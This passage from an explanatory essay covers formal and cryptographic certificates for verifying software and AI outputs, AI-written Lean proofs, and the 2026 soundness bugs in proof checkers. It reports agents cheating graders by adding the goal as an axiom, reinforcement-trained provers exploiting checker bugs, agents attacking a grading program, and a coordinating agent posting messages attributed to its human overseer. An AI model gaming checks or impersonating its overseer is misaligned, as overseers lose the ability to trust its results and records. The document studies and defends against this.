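|---|---|---|---|
| all internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| packets exchanged between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof without human help took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times as long as checking it. Once accepted, the filters ran without further safety checks. They were about ten times as fast as filters in the standard system, which interpreted each instruction and checked it as it ran, and about 25% faster than machine code with added memory checks. The TCP filter's speed made up for the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets compared with the interpreter and after 28,000 compared with the added memory checks. On the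 busy network used for measurement, which carried about 1,000 packets per second, this took roughly one second and half a minute, respectively.

Programs with loops were harder to certify. Necula and Lee had to write the loop invariant for a 39-instruction checksum routine by hand. The routine was twice as fast as the standard version, and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

The proof covers only what the policy requires, so it doesn't show that a filter accepts the right packets. The operating system's owner also has to trust the axioms, the generator and its description of the processor. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula admits that he chose the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly" and added more when a proof needed them. A single false axiom could let unsafe code through. Later versions of the method reduced what the owner has to trust by defining the machine instructions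 within the logic and proving the typing rules as lemmas.

People can also verify a program inside a proof assistant, or extract it from a proof. The result is usually a theorem about source code or a mathematical function, but the processor runs machine code, so whoever runs the program must also trust the extraction and the compiler. Proof-carrying code avoids this problem because its proof is about the exact instructions that will run, so users don't have to trust the compiler that produced them. Another solution is to verify the compiler. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a proof in Rocq that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires, so individual programs don't need their own proofs of this.

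Proofs written in proof assistants also tend to cover more than memory safety. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel, shows that its C code does what a detailed specification requires. Writing that proof took experts years, while Necula and Lee's prover handled most packet filters automatically.

### A computation that nobody has to repeat

With proof-carrying code, the recipient has to see the program, which is a problem if the program is secret or is a large AI model that nobody knows how to verify. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, June 2026) proposes attaching certificates to an AI agent's actions instead. Before an agent pays an invoice or deploys code, it would have to supply a short cryptographic proof that the action satisfies an agreed policy. The recipient would check the proof without looking inside the agent or repeating its computation.

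To make this possible, a compiler would translate the policy into polynomials. In Gabbay's translation, 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. The equation *s* = *t* becomes (*s* − *t*)², which is 0 exactly when *s* and *t* are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if at least one factor is.

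Suppose an agent may pay an invoice only if the amount *a* equals the amount *o* on the purchase order and the supplier *v* is number 7 or number 12. The policy becomes

(*a* − *o*)² + (*v* − 7)²(*v* − 12)².

For an invoice of 500 from supplier 12 with an order of 500, the value is 0 and the payment complies. If the invoice comes from supplier 9, the value is 4 × 9 = 36, so the payment doesn't comply.

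The same method can certify a computation with many steps. Gabbay's example is raising a number to a power, where each step multiplies an earlier result by the base. A table records the steps, and each row points to the row it builds on:

| Row | Base | Exponent | Result | Builds on row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 (not used) |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The translation treats each column as a polynomial in the row number. For example, the exponent in row *X* is *X* − 1. The policy requires every row either to have exponent 0 and result 1 or to follow correctly from the row it points to.

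The translation into polynomials must also require that every pointer lead to a row in the table, because a polynomial has values outside the table too. Take a false table with two rows, which state that 2¹ = 0 and 2² = 0. Row 2 points to row 1, and row 1 points to a row 0 that doesn't exist. The exponent in row *X* is *X* and the result is always 0, so the polynomials give row 0 the exponent 0 and the result 0. Both rows then follow correctly from the rows they point to, and without the extra requirement the checker would accept that 2¹ = 0. The mistake would be in the translation, so even a perfect cryptographic proof would not reveal it.

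A short proof can cover a long table because two different polynomials of degree *d* have the same value at no more than *d* points. In a typical system of this kind, the prover first commits to its polynomials, which fixes them without revealing them. The checker then tests the required equation at a random point. If the degree is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false equation passes with probability less than one in 10³². This bound holds only if the prover can't break the cryptography behind the commitment.

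Gabbay's certificate identifies the policy, the compiler version and the approved checker settings, and includes the action, the public data about it and the proof. The proof shows that some private data exist which, together with the public data, satisfy the translated policy. It doesn't show that the policy is good, that the compiler has no bugs or that somebody chose the settings properly. The public data could also be wrong. For example, an agent that can invent the purchase order can certify any payment.

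In the invoice example, the recipient could check the policy directly. A cryptographic certificate is worth producing only if the check involves private data or a long computation. Gabbay describes the design and the mathematics behind it but not a working system, and leaves open what resources producing such proofs would require.

Cryptographic certificates can also show which program produced an output, which certifying algorithms do not. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes a "proof of inference", which certifies that an output came from a given model on a given input, and a "proof of learning", which certifies that someone trained a model with particular data and settings. Neither certifies that the output is correct, so an evaluator who wants to know both that the approved model gave the answer and that the answer is right needs two certificates.

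### Checkers that ask questions

So far the checker has received a finished certificate. In an interactive proof, it instead exchanges messages with the prover and chooses its questions at random. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to act as the prover. A model answers a question and then has to convince a fixed, human-written checker that the answer is correct.

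The checker must be complete and sound. Completeness means that some honest prover can always get it to accept a correct answer. Soundness means that no prover can get it to accept a wrong answer with probability above *s*, the soundness error. This bound must hold for every question, even against provers that have unlimited computing power and know exactly how the checker works.

Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if it convinces the checker of its answer with probability at least β, on questions drawn from a fixed distribution. Because the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability at most *s*, such a model is correct with probability at least β − *s*. With β = 0.95 and *s* = 0.01, the model answers at least 94% of such questions correctly. If the distribution of questions changes, the model may convince the checker less often, but the checker still accepts wrong answers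 with probability at most *s*.

Even with a soundness error of 1%, most of the answers a checker accepts can be wrong. Suppose a poor model answers 10,000 questions, gets 10 right and proves those 10. The checker may also accept about 100 of the 9,990 wrong answers, so about nine in ten of the answers it accepts could be wrong. The error is easy to reduce by repeating the exchange with fresh random questions. The probability that a wrong answer passes all five of five repetitions is at most one in ten billion.

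For some problems, the checker needs no randomness and makes no errors. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42 is 6. It can prove this with the numbers 3 and −2. The checker confirms that 6 divides both 30 and 42, and that 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must then divide 6, so no common divisor is larger.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods and test them on greatest common divisors. In transcript learning, the model learns to imitate exchanges that the checker accepted. They prove that this works under certain assumptions, and that halving the permitted failure rate takes about four times as many examples. However, one assumption, a kind of convexity, generally doesn't hold for large neural networks. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model makes its own attempts and learns from those that the checker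 accepts, so it must already succeed occasionally. Developers now widely use versions of this second method to train language models.

All this requires a checker that can recognize correct answers, and for many questions about safety nobody knows how to write one. An evaluator may have to settle for a statistic, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) shows how a model's owner can do most of the measuring while an auditor checks the result with little effort.

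Suppose the owner claims a refusal rate of 95%, and the auditor wants to catch the owner if the true rate is 93% or less. The auditor collects 10,000 random requests, and the owner reports whether the model refused each one. If the true rate is 93%, the rate in this sample will very likely be below 93.5%, so to report 95% the owner must lie about at least 1.5% of the requests. The auditor then picks 300 of the 10,000 requests at random and tests the model on them. The chance of missing every lie is about 0.985³⁰⁰, or roughly 1%.

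In general, to detect a gap of size *g*, the owner needs on the order of 1/*g*² evaluations, but the auditor needs only about 1/*g*. Couteau and colleagues prove that neither number can be substantially lower. The auditor must still collect about 1/*g*² requests, unless both sides can generate them from agreed random numbers. The method also assumes that the owner doesn't change the model during the audit. If the two sides judge replies differently, the auditor can reliably detect only gaps larger than twice their average disagreement, which means gaps above 2 percentage points if they disagree about 1% of replies. A certified refusal rate of 95% doesn't establish what the model does with the other 5% of requests.

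### How long a certificate has to be

Three whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, form a Pythagorean triple. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red and blue so that no triple is all one color, and the certificate is such a coloring. With one bit per number, it takes up less than a kilobyte. For the numbers from 1 to 7,825, no such coloring exists. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved this with a supercomputer in 2016, and their proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, about 200 billion times as much as the coloring. They also published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which anyone can reconstruct the whole proof.

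Both results settle whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. Here, each variable stands for a number and is true if that number is red. A satisfying choice is always a short certificate, because it contains only one bit per variable. A proof that no satisfying choice exists has to rule out all 2ⁿ choices for *n* variables. Sometimes a clever argument does this in a few lines, but the rules of the proof system may not allow it.

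The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, that *n* + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only *n* holes. Resolution, one of the simplest proof systems, has a single rule: from "P or *x*" and "Q or not *x*", conclude "P or Q". A proof is complete when it reaches an empty conclusion, which shows that the formula contradicts itself. For two pigeons and one hole, let *a* mean that the first pigeon is in the hole and *b* that the second one is. The formula requires *a*, *b* and "not *a* or not *b*". The first and third give "not *b*", and combining that with *b* gives the empty conclusion.

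Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle grows exponentially with the number of holes, although the principle is obviously true. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that short proofs exist if one may also introduce new variables as abbreviations. These let one reduce the problem for *n* holes to the problem for *n* − 1 holes, and so on down to one. A claim can therefore have a short proof in one system and only enormous proofs in another. The format of the 200-terabyte proof allows such abbreviations, so a much shorter proof of that result may exist too. Still, most complexity theorists believe that any proof system with an efficient checker needs extremely long proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas.

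Even when a system has only finitely many inputs, an attacker and a defender may need certificates of very different lengths. If the system takes 1,000-bit inputs, an attacker can prove that it is unsafe by presenting a single harmful one. The defender's proof that no input is harmful could be too long for any computer to store.

Necula and Lee warn that their proofs, too, can grow exponentially with the length of the program. When a program branches, the verification condition has to cover the rest of the program once for each outcome. Thirty two-way branches in a row can produce 2³⁰ paths, more than a billion. Necula and Lee's remedy is to state what must hold at certain points in the program and prove each stretch between them separately. If the programmer does this after every 10 branches, the proof has to cover only 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 paths. The packet filters were too small to have this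 problem.

Interactive proofs can be short even when written proofs are not. Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, such as whether a formula is unsatisfiable. The exchange is short and the checker's work is modest, but the prover may need exponential time, and the checker has a small chance of being wrong.

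A cryptographic certificate could also replace an existing long proof. Checking a formal proof is a computation, so the owner of a 200-terabyte proof could in principle certify in a few kilobytes that a checker accepted it. Producing this certificate would take far more computation than running the checker once, and anyone relying on it would have to trust the cryptography as well as the checker.

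## What AI systems can now prove and verify

Requiring a proof only makes sense if developers can produce one. For decades, they could do this for small programs, such as Necula and Lee's filters, and for a few large projects, such as seL4. AI systems now write many formal proofs. They are strongest in mathematics and less reliable at verifying ordinary programs. In the best-documented attempt to verify a whole computer system, their proofs covered only part of it.

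### Mathematics

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and the 722 papers in its October release address 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, so most of them needed a general argument. The model's failure on the other 3,600 or so problems is inconclusive, as is any failed search for a proof.

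One result was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Earlier proofs had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing slice at the edge of the region where they could lie. The proof is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so a reader can quickly see what was proved. Kang and Kim note that this was one of two results OpenAI obtained outside its standard procedure. The full hypothesis, that all the non-trivial zeros have real part 1/2, followed on 20 November, when Alpöge released the Lean proof.

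Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* estimates that about a third of the release came with Lean proofs. Xena's figure is 45%, which counts papers with any Lean code. Leech and colleagues estimate that 42% came with a complete certificate. The code can also prove less than the paper it comes with. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

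Papers without Lean code are more prone to ordinary mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other papers, some of which needed repairs to their proofs.

AI systems can also translate existing proofs into Lean, a task mathematicians call autoformalization. This ability improved quickly in 2026. In May, researchers at Meta announced that they had formalized 26 textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, a swarm of agents at Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. It was the last theorem on a list of 100 that had been used as a formalization benchmark for 20 years (Xena, *FLT*, 2026). Anthropic asked Kevin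 Buzzard to examine the code, but he ran out of memory when he tried to compile it and needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. By November, Anthropic's agents could formalize the theorem in 30 hours.

The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages. Axiom reports that its system found 96 errors in 47 published papers in the process, all minor and correctable.

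Autoformalization may be more useful for safety claims than the ability to solve open problems. Engineers who design a system to be safe usually have an argument for why it is safe, and an AI system could help turn that argument into a formal proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write that AI has become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but they warn against haste because a large formalization effort done badly would probably do lasting damage.

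### Programs that come with proofs

In program verification, the task is to write a program and prove that it meets a given specification. Suppose a bank's software needs one function that creates accounts and another that looks up balances. One specification, adapted from an example in *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), is that for every ledger and every account number not yet in it, creating that account and then looking up its balance gives 0.

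The difficulty of the proof depends on the program. Suppose the ledger is a list, and the lookup function reads it from the front and returns the first matching entry. If new accounts go at the front, the lookup finds the new entry immediately, and the proof takes one step. If new accounts go at the end, the proof has to show by induction that no earlier entry matches. An agent that writes both the program and the proof can choose the version that is easier to prove.

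Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested this ability on the largest collection of specifications so far. Their tasks use three languages: Lean, Dafny, and Verus, which is for programs written in Rust. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in much of the proof. Other benchmarks use only Lean:

| Benchmark | Tasks | 2025 result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|
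| vericoding | 12,504 specifications | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean | – |
| VERINA | 189 single functions | 25.4%, nine models together | 74.6% |
| CLEVER | 161 single functions | 1 task | 59 tasks by the original rules |
| Vero | 43 software repositories | – | 27 repositories |

The 2025 scores are now mostly outdated. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports a score of 25.4% on VERINA from the original vericoding evaluation. The paper itself reran only 423 of vericoding's 7,141 Lean tasks and left out most of the Lean subsets because of their specifications. *P³* (2026) reports a newer VERINA result, in which an agent with access to Lean solved 68.8% of the tasks, or 74.6% when it planned the program and the proof together. But VERINA doesn't require programs to be fast, so an agent can sometimes succeed with an exponential-time algorithm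 that would be useless in practice.

CLEVER is harder because it starts from a description in English. The system writes its own formal specification and proves it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program satisfies the reference. In 2025, the best systems completed every step for one problem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with newer agents and more time. The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59 problems, and much of the remainder was unsolved because of errors in the benchmark. The CLEVER team accepted the finding that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong.

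When the agents could work from their own specifications instead, the best one succeeded on 151 of 157 problems. Sosso and colleagues excluded four other problems because the benchmark itself made them infeasible. Two of these required proving a conjecture that was still open. The figure of 151 depends partly on AI judgment because the agents decided whether a specification was a reasonable reading of the English, though the researchers inspected their decisions.

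Vero tests whole repositories, because single functions are a long way from the software people use. It has 43 repositories with 2,705 specifications in total. People fixed the specifications in advance, and agents had 90 minutes to write the code and prove that it met them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 repositories. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, perhaps partly because it was still writing proofs when the time ran out. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so these August scores may already understate what AI systems can do.

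GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications, but it proved every specification in only 27 of the 43 repositories. Ye and colleagues count only complete repositories because an unproved specification may mean that the program violates it. A safety evaluator would have to count the same way, because if a developer proves nine out of ten safety requirements, an attacker can still look for a way to violate the tenth.

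The unfinished specifications tended to come in clusters that depended on the same few missing invariants. The earlier example with *x* and *y* had the same difficulty, but in a large program the missing fact may concern many functions at once. Successful agents built a shared library of lemmas, which typically made up more than 70% of their proof text. Unsuccessful agents tended to work on each specification separately and kept trying to verify the existing code instead of rewriting it.

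Agents can prove more specifications when they are allowed to rewrite the code. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated reference algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. It then proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when it had to use the original code. Some agents also cheated. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove, the grader rejected its attempts at 14% for cheating. An agent might, for example, try to add the statement it is supposed to prove as an axiom, so the grader accepts only axioms on a fixed list.

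AI systems have also succeeded outside benchmarks. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI system with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a compression library written in C, into Lean. The translation passed the library's test suite, and the system then proved it correct for every possible input. The proof is about the Lean version, so it doesn't rule out bugs in the C code that other software already uses. A project that began in April 2026 aims to verify both the protocol behind the messaging app Signal and its existing Rust implementation, according to de Moura's talk that month, also called *Lean* (2026).

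### From application code to a processor

A computer system has many layers, and a proof about one of them may be worthless if the layer below doesn't behave as assumed. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an attempt to cover all of them. Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed five long-running Claude agents for five weeks on ordinary consumer subscriptions. They produced a compiler, a small executive that lets several programs share a processor, and the design of a chip containing a processor that uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The system took seven days. Most of the five weeks went into number theory, where Hickey developed the method while trying unsuccessfully to prove the twin prime conjecture.

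The chip also contains a switching network that Hickey helped design in 1990. The agents proved in Lean that its routing schedule works, a theorem Hickey had published at the time.

Lean's kernel did not check every step from specification to chip:

| What was to be shown | How the agents checked it |
|---|---|
| the compiler translates its control constructs correctly | proof in Lean |
| the routing schedule works | proof in Lean |
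| the generated parts of the circuit match their specification | proof in Lean |
| the circuit description passed to the chip-design tools matches those generated parts | SAT solver |
| the resulting network of logic gates matches the circuit description | SAT solver |

A SAT solver determines whether a logical formula is satisfiable. To compare two circuits, one writes a formula stating that their outputs differ on some input. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the circuits agree. Hickey used this method because no public tool could translate general circuit descriptions into Lean.

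Only part of the circuit came from a proof. In the design as first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the components that store one bit each, came from Lean artifacts that the kernel had checked. The other 614 came from circuit descriptions that the agents wrote directly. For these, an equivalence check can show that the gates match the description, but not that the description is what the designer needed. Hickey later submitted a larger revision and hasn't recomputed the share of flip-flops that came from Lean. The chip doesn't exist yet, so nobody has tested the design in silicon. Its estimated delivery date is in May 2027.

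Hickey decided what to prove and made sure that the agents had proved it, but never reviewed a proof. For each project, Hickey first described the goal in prose. The agents looked for gaps and contradictions in the description and interviewed Hickey about them, and the answers became the requirements. To help Hickey check what they had proved, the agents restated each formal specification in simpler terms and proved that the specification implied the restatement. The restatement might leave something out, but everything in it followed from what the agents had proved. Hickey also held 20 recorded meetings with the agents to rule on design decisions, vetoed one design, and personally took every step that couldn't be undone, such as submitting the chip.

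In two weeks of July, the kernel and the agents' checks on each other caught about 255 errors, including outdated citations and measurements that the agents had generalized too far. Hickey emphasizes that no incorrect proof entered the record, but if the kernel is sound, this follows from the project accepting only proofs that the kernel had checked. The error count is more informative because it suggests that once a kernel checks the proofs, the mistakes are mostly in the statements, designs and descriptions around them.

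Hickey does not claim that other people would get the same results, and an ordinary developer would probably have found it much harder to judge the statements. Still, one expert produced this system in weeks, while the more ambitious CompCert and seL4 took expert teams years.

### What the proofs cost

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result in the October release took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. The average seems to cover only the problems the model solved. If the failed attempts took equally long, each success took more like 32 hours, since the model solved about one problem in eleven.

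Ten earlier results, which OpenAI published in August, cost less to find. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. The model wrote the Lean certificates afterward, so this figure doesn't seem to include them. Hickey cites another result from August, in which Claude raised the proved share of zeta zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, using 31 million output tokens over about a day and a half.

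The figures for verified systems are less complete. In the last five days of Hickey's project, the agents used 28 million output tokens and added about 57,000 lines of Lean, and Hickey spent at least 37 hours on the work. The subscriptions don't show a price per request, so the dollar cost per theorem is unknown. Hickey also tried to measure how much verification added to development effort, but withdrew the result the same day because the ratio varied by a factor of 52 between runs. Hickey's main conclusion is that verification saves work when AI writes the code, because a person no longer has to read it all. That is plausible, but the project had no comparison group that worked without proofs.

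### Claims about software and claims about AI

In most of this work, a person supplied or at least approved a clear statement to be proved. The proofs were about either mathematics or ordinary software, such as ledgers and compilers, and none was about what an AI model will do.

Some safety claims, however, are about ordinary software. The program that manages files, with its policy for every request, would be an easy task compared with most in Vero. A filter that blocks forbidden actions is also ordinary software, and an evaluator can now reasonably ask for a proof that it blocks them. A proof that nothing bypasses the filter may be harder to get, because it must cover everything the surrounding system can do. Agents in Vero failed most often, 47% of the time, on a similarly global kind of specification, which requires an output to account for all the relevant inputs.

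Hickey's project also shows how an AI system can misbehave even when all its proofs are correct. Hickey first estimated the human working time in those last five days at over 44 hours, but an audit then found that a coordinating agent had been typing messages into other agents' terminals. The records attributed these messages to Hickey, including orders that he explicitly disowned. Lean checked the agents' mathematics and code, but not whether they followed their written rules.

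## Whether the checker can be trusted

Hickey could skip reading the agents' proofs because Lean's kernel had accepted them. In the same month, July 2026, the kernel also accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, but the disproof was worthless because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Someone could have used the same bug to prove any safety claim, because it allowed a proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that is false by definition, and every statement follows from False.

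### What has to be right

The trusted base of a proof assistant is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to establish its stated claim. Most of the software that helps people write proofs is outside the trusted base. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that the kernel will reject any invalid proof this software produces.

The trusted base includes the kernel, the compiler that built it, the operating system, the processor, and the library that the kernel uses for large numbers. Until August 2026, Lean's portable Linux releases came with an old version of that library, whose bugs could make Lean reach incorrect results in rare cases, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026). Accidental hardware errors are less of a worry because a second run on another machine will usually expose them.

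The axioms matter too, because the kernel only checks that a proof follows from them. An author who adds "this program is safe" as an axiom can prove the program safe in one line. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, and gaps in the proof also appear in that list because Lean treats a missing proof as an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, an axiom that equivalent statements are equal, and an axiom that objects become equal when a construction merges them.

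Software outside the kernel also determines what the statement means. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines + as multiplication and then proves 1 + 0 = 0. The proof is valid, because 1 × 0 = 0, and it needs no suspicious axioms, but Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0.

Some proofs enlarge the trusted base. To save time, a proof in Lean may run a calculation as compiled code and accept the result as an axiom, so the compiler must also be correct. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits used this feature to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the error to a Lean function for cutting a piece out of a text, whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition in one extreme case. One returned the whole text and the other returned an empty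 one, so Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. The kernel had worked correctly, and the list of axioms showed a fourth, non-standard entry.

### Colleagues and models

Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts unreviewed AI proofs as malicious. A colleague's proof can usually be trusted if the editor marks the theorem as proved and the axioms are standard. A colleague who hits a bug in Lean by accident will probably notice that the proof was too easy and report the bug.

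A model trained by reinforcement learning gets its reward when the checker accepts its proof. Suppose one attempt in a million triggers a bug that makes the checker accept a wrong proof. A mathematician will probably never see this happen. In a training run with a hundred million attempts, it will happen about a hundred times, and each time the reward will make the model more likely to do it again. As Rute points out, this can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

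Something like this may already have happened by May 2025. Because of a bug in one of Lean's search commands, a theorem could be reported as proved without having passed the kernel. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, report that at least three of the proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. They expect models trained this way to exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Similarly, according to Kang and Kim, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 first attacked the program that graded their tasks.

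Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest possible check during training. But in the discussion that Rute started, Chris Bailey, who wrote an independent Lean checker called Nanoda, objected that a full recheck is unsuitable for a training loop because it can take too much time and computation. Developers often use a quicker check. For example, the proof search in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gets its reward from a server that compiles each attempt and reports errors and gaps, though the paper also argues for kernel-level audits.

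A homemade audit can also fail. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) uses Lean to check theorems about control systems. Its first audit read the list of axioms from the build log, but a proof file can print a fake list into that log, and the audit accepted a proof of False. The new version examines the proof's dependencies directly, and is tested with a planted false axiom that it must reject.

### How to check an untrusted proof

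Rute proposed an official tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources, and Lean's developers later released one, initially to judge AI systems in a mathematics competition. Lean's *Comparator* works as follows:

1. The evaluator writes the statement in a file of their own and leaves the proof blank.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what the file can change. This is necessary because compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code.
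3. It exports the result to a data file, which contains definitions, statements and proofs but no code that could run.
4. It checks that the submitted theorem is the same as the evaluator's, including every definition that the statement uses.
5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on the evaluator's list.
6. It replays the exported proofs in the official kernel and, if the evaluator wants, in Nanoda.

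The proof of 1 + 0 = 0 would fail at step 4, because + still means addition in the evaluator's file. The short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would fail at step 5. People can also test the exported file with other checkers, such as lean4lean, which is written in Lean.

The procedure still assumes that the sandbox, operating system and hardware work, and that at least one of the kernels is correct. It also assumes that the evaluator has not already compiled the submitted file, since compiling it could have altered the evaluator's own file to state an easier theorem.

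Comparator can't check whether an answer the submitter supplies is the kind the evaluator wanted. Suppose the evaluator asks for a statement S, meant to be simply "true" or "false", and a proof that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to S. The submitter can choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as S, which makes the proof trivial. Lean's developers therefore advise having a person or another program check such answers.

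### The faults found in 2026

People used AI systems to find many faults in proof assistants in 2026. In Rocq, they found seven proofs of False with Claude's help. The main cases in Lean were these:

| First fixed in | Kind of fault | What other checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | the kernel lacked a check, which code running in the same process could exploit | Comparator was not affected |
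| 4.32.2, 28 July | the kernel skipped a type check on part of a complicated datatype | Comparator with only the official kernel was affected; an up-to-date Nanoda was not |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Nanoda rejected the false proofs |
| 4.33.1, 21 August | a faulty test for whether something is a proposition let data be taken out of a proof | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
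| 4.33.1, 21 August | a counter overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | checkers that don't use Lean's runtime software were not affected |
| 4.34.0, 14 September | compiled code disagreed with a function's definition | the list of axioms showed the problem |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). To exploit it, an attacker already had to be running code inside Lean, where there are simpler ways to cheat.

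The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was more serious. Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, produced it with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

The disproof also passed a week-old version of Nanoda, but because of a different bug. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but the old version failed to check a name in another kind of expression. The disproof got past both checkers by putting an expression that the old Nanoda wrongly accepted in the part that the official kernel skipped. The Nanoda bug was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report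 about Nanoda.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the kernel bug could be exploited even through Comparator, and advises people who check untrusted proofs to update both checkers. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these datatypes was translated from the kernel's.

OpenAI's internal models found the three faults fixed in August, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported them. The fixes are also part of version 4.34.0. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) notes that only deliberately constructed input triggers these faults, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who compile only their own work. In response, the developers added further defenses, such as having the kernel recheck some rules it generates, which it previously trusted.

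These were mistakes in programs, not contradictions in Lean's theory, and they are not unique to Lean. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, another widely used proof assistant, among many others.

### Will the kernels or the models improve faster?

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said of the Collatz case that "this is going to keep happening", because AI systems are very good at exploiting kernel bugs (quoted in Brossard (2026), *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*). But he also thinks that diverse kernels converge on correctness. The false disproof needed two separate bugs in two programs, and both are now fixed.

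Lean's developers run a public comparison of checkers that supports this view. By 28 November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena had 36 entries, in languages from Rust to COBOL, and 97 invalid proofs that each should reject. The official kernel, Nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, while nine entries accepted at least one. Lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, which is inconvenient but not dangerous. Running a second checker can take little processor time. The official kernel needs about 34 minutes of it to check Mathlib, and the fastest entry needs about one.

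Fewer of the entries are independent than their number suggests. Some are versions of the same program, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Even separately written kernels can share a mistake. The faulty test for propositions affected both the official kernel and Nanoda, so an evaluator who used both before the August fix would probably have accepted the false proof.

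Multiplying error rates is also misleading when an attacker chooses which proofs to submit. If two unrelated checkers each miss one invalid proof in a thousand, both will miss only about one in a million of the invalid proofs that turn up by chance. But a model rewarded only when both checkers accept will search for invalid proofs that both miss.

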